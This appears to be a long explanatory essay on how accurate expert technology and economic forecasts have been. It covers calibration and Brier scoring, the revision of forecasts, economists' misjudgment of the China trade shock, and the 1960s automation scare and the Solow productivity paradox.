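# The Track Record of Expert Predictions About Technology, and How Much Weight AI Risk Surveys Deserve

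## How expert predictions are collected, revised and scored

Expert predictions about technology are statements by specialists about things nobody can yet observe, such as when a machine will be able to do a given task, how many power stations a country will build, or how likely a reactor is to melt down. Governments and companies use them because they often have to make decisions before they know the outcome. Economists have made such predictions about trade and computers, engineers about nuclear power, atmospheric chemists about the ozone layer, and molecular biologists about moving genes between organisms. More recently, researchers have begun to survey AI specialists on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Nobody can check those answers yet, but the outcomes of many older predictions are known, so one can see how much the experts revised them and how accurate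 the final ones were.

### Asking the experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for their estimates, usually as numbers or probabilities. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many elicitations on climate and energy. In his 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns against treating the method as a cheap replacement for research and says it should be used when a decision cannot wait for the research to finish. He also insists on numbers, because words such as "likely" mean very different things to different people. When members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put figures on the words proposed for its cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of ten thousand.

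A good interview asks for the expert's single best estimate last, because people who start from one number tend to stay too close to it, a habit psychologists call anchoring. Morgan gives the example of a colleague who has often driven to the airport. Morgan first asks for the longest time the drive could take in normal traffic, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight, and he raises his maximum to 65. He puts the minimum at 25 to 30 minutes. He then gives a 98% chance of arriving in under 60 minutes and a 65% chance of needing more than 40. Morgan also likes to bring a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a group's published results. Sometimes the expert had forgotten those results, but more often the expert knows them and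 has reasons for distrusting them.

The question needs as much care as the interview. The European Food Safety Authority uses elicitation when it assesses hazards, and its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question, a review of the evidence and a record of the experts' reasoning. The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff gives a good example in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. In October 2005, Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts for the probability that the H5N1 bird flu virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years, rather than whether it was dangerous. They defined "efficient" as spreading through at least two generations of human cases, so the forecasts could be checked three years later.

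Surveys cover more people and lose most of this. Hundreds of respondents answer fixed questions, and nobody is there to say "has it ever taken longer?" Someone then has to boil the answers down. Suppose five experts put the chance of some accident at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 13.6%, and most of it comes from one person. Neither figure is a consensus in the ordinary sense of a view that the experts share, though economists do use "consensus forecast" for a plain average of forecasts that may disagree sharply. Morgan would rather display the whole spread, since a combined figure may match nobody's actual judgment. (How best to pool the answers of AI researchers is a harder question.)

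### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. As the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) explains, someone who claims to be 80% sure should be right roughly 80% of the time. A single forecast cannot show whether a person is calibrated, so testing this requires many forecasts, grouped by the probability given. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) did this with 85 forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

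The same test works for ranges. An expert who gives a 90% range for each of many quantities should find the true value inside about nine times in ten. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, an article in the magazine Resources, describes a method that uses this test. The experts also answer about ten questions from their own field whose answers the organisers can look up, and an expert whose 90% ranges contain only two of the ten answers scores badly. A second score measures how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can be right by giving a very wide range.

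That points to a weakness of calibration as a measure. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone with a picnic to plan. The Brier score, named after the Weather Bureau's Brier, takes account of both faults. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In symbols, for n forecasts p with outcomes o:

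Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here is a forecaster with four questions.

| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 20% | No | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.95, an average of about 0.24 over the four forecasts. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, so three decent forecasts and one confident miss did only slightly better.

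Because the gap is squared, a forecaster who believes the chance is p but announces q has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This is lowest when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. Brier intended this, since meteorologists had long complained that scoring systems tempted them to game the scores when they should have been studying the weather. His original version summed the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible. On that scale ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant 30%. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of a large US government forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 used the original scale, so scores from that tournament are twice what they would be on the modern one.

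The Brier score is nearly useless for rare disasters. If one expert gives a catastrophe a 2% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.000001. The first probability is twenty times the second, but both scores round to zero at three decimal places.

### Drift and error

Drift is the change over time in what experts as a group predict about the same matter. Error is the gap between a prediction and what happened. Suppose engineers expect a plant to cost $2 billion, and ten years later they expect $5 billion. The drift is $3 billion, whatever the final cost. If the plant costs $6 billion, the early error was $4 billion and the later one $1 billion. If it costs $2 billion, the early prediction was right and the later one was off by $3 billion. Drift alone is not enough to tell which prediction was wrong, or whether both were. The predictions must concern the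 same matter, because a survey average can also move when the organisers reword the question or invite different people, even if no expert has changed their mind.

Estimates can also be wrong without drifting, and a classic example comes from physics. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared successive published values of quantities such as the speed of light with the error bars physicists had attached to them, and found that the bars were too narrow. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by only 0.6%, but that was three times the stated standard deviation. The error came from a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. According to Morgan's reading of the same data, the recommended ranges for the speed of light excluded today's value for over two decades.

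*Escape from Zanzibar*, by the philosopher Alistair Isaac (2022), traces that episode. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. By 1957 the official figure was 299,792.5, about four of Birge's standard deviations higher. Wartime engineers had already found that a British system for guiding bombers by radar worked better with a higher speed than the official one. Yet the evidence had looked good, because six investigators using four different methods had produced eight results that agreed with one another twice as well as their error bars implied they should. Birge later explained that an investigator whose apparatus gives an odd number looks for faults, but stops looking as soon as the number is near the one everybody expects.

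Isaac notes that the error range was narrow partly because Birge estimated the leading experiment's spread from only its "good" observations. When all the data are included, that experiment's result is only 1.3 standard deviations from the modern value. Even so, physicists held a steady and nearly unanimous view for over a decade, and it was wrong by more than they had allowed for. Agreement among experts who can see one another's answers is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

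This kind of overconfidence extends beyond physicists. Morgan cites 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true answer only 2% of the time, and finds that the ranges were too narrow in almost every study. People tend to be less overconfident when giving 80% ranges, so researchers sometimes ask for those instead, as in *Health Opportunity Costs*, a 2020 study of medical spending. Learning more can also widen a range. According to *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, estimates of future sea-level rise have spread apart in recent decades as modelling improved.

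### Why nobody should be able to foresee a revision

Experts should revise their forecasts when they learn something, but they should not expect those revisions to go up or down on average. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance today and expects to give it 40% by next spring already has grounds for saying 40%. Suppose a report is due that has a 40% chance of being alarming, which would raise the forecast from 30% to 60%, and a 60% chance of being reassuring, which would lower it to 10%. The average forecast after the report is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, the same as today's. If the average were different, today's forecast would be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

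If forecasts already contain all the available news, one revision should not help predict the next. Nordhaus (1987) tested this in *Forecasting Efficiency*, using forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, an earlier study of about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982, Nordhaus and Steven Durlauf suggested three explanations: forecasters take in news slowly, dislike large sudden changes, and may herd.

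People can also revise their predictions too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads is 25%. A head on the first toss raises it to 50%, and a tail lowers it to zero. Once both coins have landed, the squared changes in probability add up to 3/16 on average, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. For any yes-or-no question that gets settled, the expected total of squared changes should equal p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Augenblick and Rabin applied this to more than three thousand forecasters answering nearly 300 questions on world events, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. These excess changes can cancel out, unlike the drift in one direction that Nordhaus found.

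A long run of revisions in one direction is a sign of bias. If up and down were equally likely each time, six revisions would all go the same way about 3% of the time. But the probability of any event that has happened must have climbed to 100%, so a steady climb on one question picked out afterwards is weak evidence of bias. The 3% figure also assumes that steps up and down are similar in size. A sensible forecaster can make many small downward revisions in a row if each time there was a small chance of a very large upward one.

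### Dates that recede without a mistake

An expert's predicted date can move later even when the expert has made no mistake. Take an event with a constant 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it has still not happened after n years is 0.98 to the power n, which falls below one half in the 35th year. An expert who knows this in 2010 gives 2045 as the median date, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the event has not happened by 2016, the chance is still 2% a year and the median wait is still about 35 years, so the expert now gives 2051.

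The probabilities show that no rule has been broken. In 2010 the chance of the event by 2045 was 51%. In 2016, with 29 years left and the event yet to occur, it was 44%. But in 2010 there was also an 11% chance that the event would occur within those six years, which would have raised the figure to 100%. The average of the two possible 2016 figures, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 51%.

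An expert's predicted date can reasonably move later by more than a year for each year that passes. Suppose that in 2010 an expert thinks a technology's yearly chance of arriving is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The median arrival date is then 2024. If the technology has not arrived by 2016, the lower rate becomes more likely, and the median moves ten years later, to 2034. An observer who saw only the two dates might think the expert just kept putting off the date.

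Each postponement of a predicted date may look reasonable at the time, but that doesn't excuse a poor record over many events. If experts give median dates for fifty separate inventions, roughly half should exist by their dates. If only five do, the dates were too early. The same reasoning applies when AI researchers' dates for AI milestones move earlier or later.

### Five kinds of claim

Experts make five kinds of predictions about a technology or an economic shock: when a capability will arrive, how much will be built and at what cost, what the average effect will be, who will gain or lose, and how likely a catastrophe is. They can be good at one kind and poor at another, and each kind is checked differently.

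Scoring a forecast of when a technology will arrive means comparing dates, with the complication just described, and agreeing on what counts as arrival. Construction and cost are the easiest outcomes to check, because there are records of how many reactors were built and what they cost, but they are not easy to predict. Morgan cautions that the more an outcome depends on individual and social behaviour, the more one should ask whether anybody has predictive expertise at all. The number of plants a country builds depends on voters, interest rates and regulators as well as on physics.

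Average effects pose a different difficulty because nobody observes them. The effect of computers on wages is the difference between actual wages and what wages would have been without computers, and economists have to estimate the latter. Their estimates can change, so the outcome used to score a prediction is sometimes another expert judgment. A prediction can also be right about the average but miss what people care about. If 90 workers each gain $1,000 and 10 workers each lose $9,000, the average effect is zero. An economist who predicted zero would be right, but the prediction may not have been useful to the 10 workers who lost money.

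Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are the hardest to score. If the disaster is rare, decades without one fit an estimate of one in a thousand almost as well as an estimate of one in a million. If it is human extinction, no one would survive to score the estimate. Evaluators therefore have to rely on near misses, the failure rates of parts, the same experts' record on questions that have resolved, and whether their estimates drift as they learn more.

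## Trade with China and American jobs

Economists who studied trade with low-wage countries made two of the kinds of claim just described, about the average effect and about who would gain or lose. During the 1990s, most thought this trade made the United States richer on average and did modest harm to less educated workers. During the 2010s, many concluded that imports from China had badly damaged particular towns and their workers. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade, in 2001, so there has been time to check the earlier views.

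### How economists reached the 1990s consensus

The pay gap between skilled and unskilled Americans widened sharply in the 1980s, while newly industrialising countries, mostly in Asia, were exporting far more manufactured goods. Trade theory suggested the two might be connected. A country that buys clothes and toys from places with plenty of cheap labour needs fewer unskilled workers, so their wages can fall even as national income rises. Economists disagreed about how large this effect was compared with that of new technology, the main rival explanation.

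Most studies estimated trade's effect on the labour market by counting the skilled and unskilled workers needed to make a country's exports, and those who would be needed to make its imports at home. If the exports need mostly skilled workers and the imports would have needed mostly unskilled ones, trade affects the labour market much as if skilled workers had left the country and unskilled workers had arrived.

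Paul Krugman, a trade economist who later won the Nobel prize, applied this method to Europe, assuming that wages could not adjust and workers lost their jobs instead. In *Growing World Trade*, Krugman (1995) treated all the rich countries as one economy, which imported manufactured goods worth 1.75% of its output from newly industrialising countries. Making those goods at home would have taken extra unskilled labour equal to 0.82% of total employment, while the exports that paid for them used extra skilled labour equal to 0.41%. People who lose their jobs also spend less, which eliminates more jobs, and Krugman allowed for this by multiplying the 0.41 by 1.5, the number of unskilled workers for each skilled one. The total loss was 0.82 + (0.41 × 1.5), or about 1.43% of employment, roughly a fifth of the rise in European unemployment since the early 1970s.

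Krugman thought labour counting had a problem in the United States, where wages can fall, because trade changes the wages on which the count depends. He built a small model of the whole economy and used it to work out how much trade would accompany a given change in wages. In the model, if trade had raised the pay of skilled workers by 3% relative to that of unskilled workers, imports would have been worth 2.2% of output. The rich countries actually imported less than that, so the true effect on relative wages had to be smaller than 3%. Krugman estimated the effect at about a tenth of the rise in American wage inequality.

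He called such figures "glorified back-of-the-envelope estimates", but other economists got similar ones. In a comment printed with the paper, Richard Cooper listed five. George Borjas, Richard Freeman and Lawrence Katz had attributed at most 15% of the growth in the pay gap between workers with and without college degrees to imports. Robert Lawrence and Matthew Slaughter had attributed none of it to imports. Cooper's own figure was 10% of the relative fall in unskilled production workers' wages. Adrian Wood's estimate was the highest. He attributed 5% of the fall in manufacturing employment to imports from developing countries, then multiplied that by four, partly to allow for labour-saving inventions that firms had adopted under pressure from imports.

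The word "consensus" needs some care here because these percentages are shares of different things and the economists were still arguing over method. In *Technology, Trade, and Factor Prices*, Krugman defended the studies that found a small role for trade against harsh attacks by trade theorists. In December 1995, Sachs and Shatz's *International Trade and Wage Inequality in the United States* still described the range of opinion as enormous.

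Cooper also assumed that shops, restaurants and hotels could absorb the workers whom imports pushed out of factories, with only a small fall in wages. This assumption turned out to matter more than the percentages in Cooper's comment. The American textile, clothing and leather industries had 1.9 million production workers in 1990, while shops, restaurants and hotels employed 27 million people, six million more than a decade earlier. These figures made it plausible that there would be enough jobs, but they were not evidence that a laid-off garment worker would get one.

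Krugman grew less sure as trade kept growing. By 2008 American imports from developing countries had risen a great deal, mostly in goods such as computers, which seem to compete with skilled workers. But Krugman (2008) pointed out that developing countries seemed to be doing the unskilled part of making them. He thought the effect on wage inequality could therefore be significant, but that the available data were too coarse to tell.

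### Forecasts of NAFTA and of China's entry to the WTO

Krugman estimated the effect of trade that had already happened. Other economists forecast the effects of particular trade agreements, which makes their work easier to check against the results. They mostly used applied general equilibrium models, which simulate several economies whose industries buy from one another. The forecaster fits the model to data from a base year, cuts the tariffs, and solves for the new prices, wages and trade flows.

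The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, was a large test of trade models. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, Kehoe (2003) compared three of the best-known NAFTA models with later data and concluded that they had drastically underestimated the growth in trade. Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA* gives the numbers for two models, one of which had two versions. The table shows the lowest and highest of these forecasts, with trade measured relative to each country's GDP.

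| Total trade relative to GDP | Forecast change | Actual change, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican exports | 11% to 51% | 120% |
| Mexican imports | 12% to 34% | 64% |
| Canadian exports | 4% to 26% | 67% |
| Canadian imports | 4% to 12% | 58% |
| US exports | 3% to 8% | 39% |
| US imports | 2% to 10% | 46% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because NAFTA was not the only thing that happened between 1989 and 2008. China's rise alone would have raised US imports. A fairer test is whether the forecasters picked out the industries in which trade grew most. A correlation of 1 between forecast and actual growth would mean they had the pattern exactly right, and a correlation of 0 would mean their forecasts were unrelated to it. Kehoe reported in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* that the correlations for models presented at a 1992 government conference averaged about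 zero. One model's forecasts of Mexican imports from the rest of North America had a correlation of −0.12 with actual growth. Its forecast for tobacco products was a 12% fall in trade, but the trade grew by 576%.

Kehoe argues that the models were based on the assumption that existing trade shows what a country is good at making, so they predicted growth mainly in goods that were already heavily traded. Growth actually came disproportionately from goods that countries had hardly traded before. Of 1,855 products that Canada sold to Mexico, 1,326 made up only a tenth of the trade, and trade in products like these tends to jump after an agreement. Predictions from a crude rule based only on each industry's share of such products had a correlation of 0.47 with the growth of Mexican imports.

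Kehoe found the crude rule after the event, so it calls for caution, but newer models have not obviously done better than the old ones. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, tested a model that governments widely use on four later agreements, including those between the United States and Chile and between China and New Zealand. The model's predictions had an average correlation of zero with what happened, compared with 0.49 for the crude rule. The same family of models had forecast the effects of a Spanish tax reform well, so the weakness may be particular to trade. Shikher's newer model has a correlation of 0.95 for NAFTA, but he built it after the outcome was known.

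The U.S. International Trade Commission used a model of this kind when China was negotiating to join the WTO. Its *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) estimated that China's tariff cuts would raise American exports to China by 10.1% and imports from China by 6.9%, or $4.4 billion. It estimated that American GDP, the wages of skilled workers and the wages of less skilled workers would each change by less than 0.05%. The Commission did expect losses in footwear, clothing, wood products and other light manufacturing.

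These small estimates mainly reflected China's tariff cuts, because the United States did not have to cut its own tariffs and the Commission's staff mostly could not quantify the other barriers that China would remove. A later surge of imports therefore does not by itself prove that the 6.9% figure was wrong. But anyone who read the report as a forecast of how trade with China would affect American workers had very little warning of what followed.

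President Clinton presented the deal as good for both countries, and an adviser said it would eventually shrink the trade deficit with China. Some critics warned otherwise. *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal*, by Robert Scott of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, projected a deficit of $131 billion by 2010 and the loss of 817,000 jobs over the decade. Scott was right about the direction, but his method was poor. He treated the Commission's one-off changes as if they would recur every year, and he converted dollars into jobs at a fixed rate of 13,000 per billion. He also expected China to devalue its currency soon after joining, which it did not do. The actual deficit in 2010 was about $273 billion, more than twice even his pessimistic projection.

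### Comparing places

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013), the study that changed many economists' minds, compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007 instead of starting from a model of the whole economy. Some places had specialised more than others in products that China came to export, such as furniture. If imports from China destroy jobs, employment should have done worse in those places.

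To measure exposure, the researchers share out the growth in imports according to where each industry's workers are. Suppose imports of Chinese furniture rise by $10 billion, and American furniture makers employ 500,000 people. A town with 5,000 of them has 1% of the industry, so it gets 1% of the new imports, or $100 million. If the town has 100,000 workers in all, its exposure is $1,000 per worker. A town of the same size with only 500 furniture workers has an exposure of $100. Doing this for every industry and adding up gives each place a total:

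Exposure of place i = Σ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in place i and industry j, Lⱼ is the industry's national workforce, Lᵢ is the place's workforce, ΔMⱼ is the growth in imports from China, and the sum runs over industries.

A simple comparison could still mislead. If Americans suddenly want more furniture, imports and local furniture jobs may both rise, which would hide any damage from imports. If American furniture firms are failing because they are badly run, imports will rise, and a researcher would wrongly blame China for the decline. Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore used an instrument, a second variable that moves with the one of interest but is unaffected by the influences that distort the comparison. Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports in the same industries to other high-income countries. When Chinese furniture exports to several rich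 countries rise at once, the likely reason is that China has become better at making furniture. The method would still mislead if something else, such as a new machine, had affected the same industries in all the rich countries at the same time.

Places with more exposure to Chinese imports had higher unemployment, more people who had stopped looking for work, and lower wages. In their working paper, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2012) also found that payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and healthcare rose sharply there. They attributed a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment over the period to imports from China, and called that figure conservative. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) also counted jobs lost at suppliers and elsewhere in the economy, and estimated that competition from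 China eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

### What the critics dispute

Jonathan Rothwell, an economist at the polling company Gallup, argued in 2017 that the China studies confused local exposure with national trends because they pooled the 1990s with the 2000s. When he analysed the decades separately, he found much weaker effects. Autor, Dorn and Hanson rejected his method and stood by their results.

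Others accept the estimates but question how much they explain. *You Autor Know*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares two hypothetical areas, each with 200,000 working-age people and 20,000 manufacturing workers in 2000. One is among the tenth of places least exposed to China and the other among the most exposed tenth. On the 2013 estimates, the more exposed area would have had about 2,700 fewer manufacturing workers than the other by 2007, a gap equal to more than one in eight of its factory jobs but under 1.4% of its working-age people. It is hard to believe that a gap of this size alone could account for all the social and political troubles that commentators have since blamed on China, though it was still a disaster for many of the 2,700.

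The most basic limitation of comparing places is that it shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, and misses anything that affected all places equally. Suppose exposed towns lost 2% of their jobs while unexposed towns gained 1%, perhaps because cheap Chinese parts helped their firms grow. The gap of three percentage points would be the same if exposed towns lost 3% and the others stayed level, or if exposed towns lost 4% and the others lost 1%, but the national result would be quite different in each case. To turn local gaps into a national total, researchers have to assume something about the places that imports hardly touched, usually that they neither gained nor lost jobs. Comparisons between industries have the same limitation, so it also applies to the figure of 2.0 to 2.4 million.

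Autor, Dorn and Hanson do not claim to have added up all the costs and benefits of trade with China. They can reply that the old view depended on displaced workers moving to the places and industries that gained, and that they found little of this in their data. Autor told the public radio newsletter Planet Money, for its article *Why economists got free trade with China so wrong*, that workers in the affected areas became less likely to move away. Gains elsewhere may have improved the national total, but they did not reach many of those who had lost their jobs.

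Krugman (2019), in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, reached a similar conclusion about factory jobs using national totals rather than local data. He estimated that the surge in America's trade deficit had cut manufacturing's share of the economy by about 1.5 percentage points, enough to explain more than half of the roughly 20% fall in manufacturing employment between 1997 and 2005. The estimate covers trade with all countries, not just China, and assumes that the deficit caused the fall in factory output. Krugman adds that deficits explain little of the long shift towards a service economy.

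### Places that recovered and workers who did not

Someone who held the 1990s consensus could have accepted all this and still expected the damage to fade. The evidence on whether it does has shifted more than once. In *The China shock* (2016), Autor, Dorn and Hanson reviewed the research and wrote that it challenged much of what economists believed about how labour markets adjust. Their *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) followed the exposed areas to 2019. Growth in competition from China had levelled off by 2010, but employment and income per person in those areas were still lower in 2019 than they would otherwise have been.

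In 2025 Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, used more precise data to track places and workers separately. By Planet Money's account, they found that employment rates in the affected places had mostly recovered by 2019, a more encouraging result than the one from 2021. The new jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and health care, much as Cooper had supposed. But mostly different people took them, including immigrants, US-born Latinos and younger workers with college degrees. The former factory workers mostly left the labour force or stayed in shrinking industries where their pay stagnated. Judging the adjustment only by a town's employment rate in 2019 would therefore have missed what happened to them.

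### What economists got right and what they missed

In 2012, when the first results of the China studies were already circulating, the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists about trade with China. The Kent Clark Center's *China-US Trade* reports that all 34 who answered agreed that the trade made most Americans better off, for instance through cheaper goods. On whether some Americans who made competing products, such as clothing and furniture, were worse off, 33 agreed and one was uncertain. Autor, who was on the panel, agreed that most Americans gained, and under the second question he referred readers to his own paper.

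The first answer has held up reasonably well, though the China studies do not measure the average effect. The theory behind it is old, the fall in prices is real, and the economists who documented the harm did not withdraw it. The second answer was also right, but the question was too easy because, as panellist Aaron Edlin remarked, someone loses from almost anything. The panel did not have to estimate how many people would lose, how much, or for how long, which economists had misjudged. Anil Kashyap expected "some adjustment" over the medium run and rated his confidence in his answer at 1, the lowest on the panel.

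In 2019, Krugman gave several reasons for the mistake. He still thinks the mid-1990s estimates were probably right for their time, when rich countries' imports of manufactured goods from developing countries were about 2% of their GDP. But these exports later tripled as a share of the world economy. Their effect on wages probably did not triple, because an imported iPhone contains much work done by skilled people in countries like Japan. Still, the effect grew far more than the consensus had allowed for. The consensus models also left out trade deficits. That may be reasonable in the long run, but a deficit that widens quickly can close factories faster than new employers open.

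Krugman says, as a partial excuse, that nobody in 1995 could have known how fast trade would grow or how large the deficit would become. But he says he and his colleagues also made a major mistake by studying broad classes of workers, such as those without a college education, and seldom looking at particular industries and towns. Autor adds that economists had little experience of competition from a vast low-paid workforce, because earlier expansions of trade had mostly been between rich countries, and that their theoretical models made moving to a new job look easy.

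So the change in expert opinion was only partly a revision of one estimate. Krugman attributed a tenth of the national pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers to trade. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed a quarter of lost factory jobs to it, over a later period with much more trade. Both estimates could be correct. The error in the 1990s was largely to infer from a small national effect that the people affected would soon be all right, which few economists had tested.

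## Computers, automation, AI and jobs

In the 1990s, most economists who thought that trade explained little of the growing pay gap blamed new technology, especially computers. Expert opinion about computers and work had already reversed once in the previous thirty years. In the early 1960s, many people feared that automation would leave millions permanently without jobs. By the late 1980s, economists were asking why computers seemed to have so little effect on the economy.

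### The automation scare of the 1960s

After the Korean War ended in 1953, American unemployment rose gradually from about 3%, and each boom left it higher than the boom before. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum blaming "cybernation", its word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that these machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour, and that millions would be unable to buy what the machines made because most people get their income from a job.

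The committee had figures to support this. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average. Unemployment had not fallen below 5.5% in the 1960s, and the committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out the many who had given up looking. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts. It expected automation to reach services next, so private firms would create few jobs in the coming years.

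That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study the question. The New York Review of Books noted that only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists, one of them Robert Solow of MIT. The rest included union leaders and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in any recommendation about computers. In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. If output per hour rises by 3% a year, the labour force grows by 1.5% and average working hours fall by 0.5%, output has to grow by 4% a year to keep unemployment level. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points would have kept unemployment level. After 1960 output grew by just over 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1%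 by the end of 1965.

The Commission also had evidence against the idea that machines had made uneducated workers unemployable. After the tax cut of 1964 raised demand, unemployment among people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates barely moved. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue, with the workers employers like best at the front. When demand rises, employers reach further back. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the Commission wrote. It accepted that particular workers and towns would suffer, and recommended public jobs and a guaranteed minimum income. Three union leaders on the Commission signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

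The outcome was much closer to the Commission's view than to the committee's. Unemployment was down to 3.8% in the month the Commission reported, according to the Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog. Spending on the Vietnam War helped, as the Commission's members acknowledged. The lasting surge in productivity that the committee had inferred from three good years never came either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1948 to 1960, 3.0% a year from 1960 to 1973 and only 1.1% a year from 1973 to 1981.

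The Commission itself projected that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964, if the government kept unemployment at 3%. About 86 million did, but unemployment averaged 8.5% that year, after an oil shock and a deep recession. The projected number of jobs was nearly right despite the much higher unemployment, partly because more women had joined the labour force than expected. The Commission was also right that inventions affect the economy slowly. Its studies suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, and computers did not noticeably raise national productivity until the late 1990s.

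Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made a much bolder technical forecast in a 1960 essay, which he reprinted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original for the charity Open Philanthropy, found that Simon expected people to keep plenty of jobs because of comparative advantage, although the forecast is often quoted as a prediction that human work would end. If a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as fast at cleaning hotel rooms, its owner will use it for bookkeeping and hire people to clean, as long as such machines are costly. Simon thought people would keep work in rough and irregular surroundings, as well as services that depend on meeting the customer face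 to face.

Simon's technical forecast failed, since no machine in 1980 came close to doing every kind of work a person could do, but his economic forecast did well. In a 1966 letter in The New York Review of Books, he argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He was replying to the economist Robert Heilbroner, who, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts, had warned that machines would gradually make human labour redundant. Simon was too optimistic about incomes, however. His letter put the average at $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, doubling every twenty years, or growing by about 3.5% a year. Output per hour, which limits how fast incomes can rise over decades, grew by 2.2% a year from 1948 to 2018, a rate at which incomes rise by only about 55% in twenty years.

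### Solow's paradox

Companies bought many computers during the 1970s and 1980s, yet productivity growth was at its weakest since World War II. Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a line quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*. Economists have since called this puzzle the Solow paradox.

Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, assessed the usual explanations for the paradox. Some economists thought computers made up too small a share of firms' buildings and equipment to matter. Others doubted the statistics, because banks and insurers were among the heaviest buyers of computers and nobody has a good way to measure what a bank produces. Optimists thought the gains would come late. The historian Paul David had argued in 1990 that the larger gains from electricity came late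 too, because factory owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and only decades later gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

Forecasters mostly assumed that the slump would continue, and Anderson and Kliesen (2005) show how wrong they were in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*. In early 1996 White House economists projected that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year through 2002. In 1997 Alan Blinder of Princeton put the trend at 1.1%. Actual growth from 1997 to 2005 averaged 3.3%. The forecasts were wrong partly because the first official figures for 1995 and 1996 showed no pick-up, though later revisions revealed that one had already begun.

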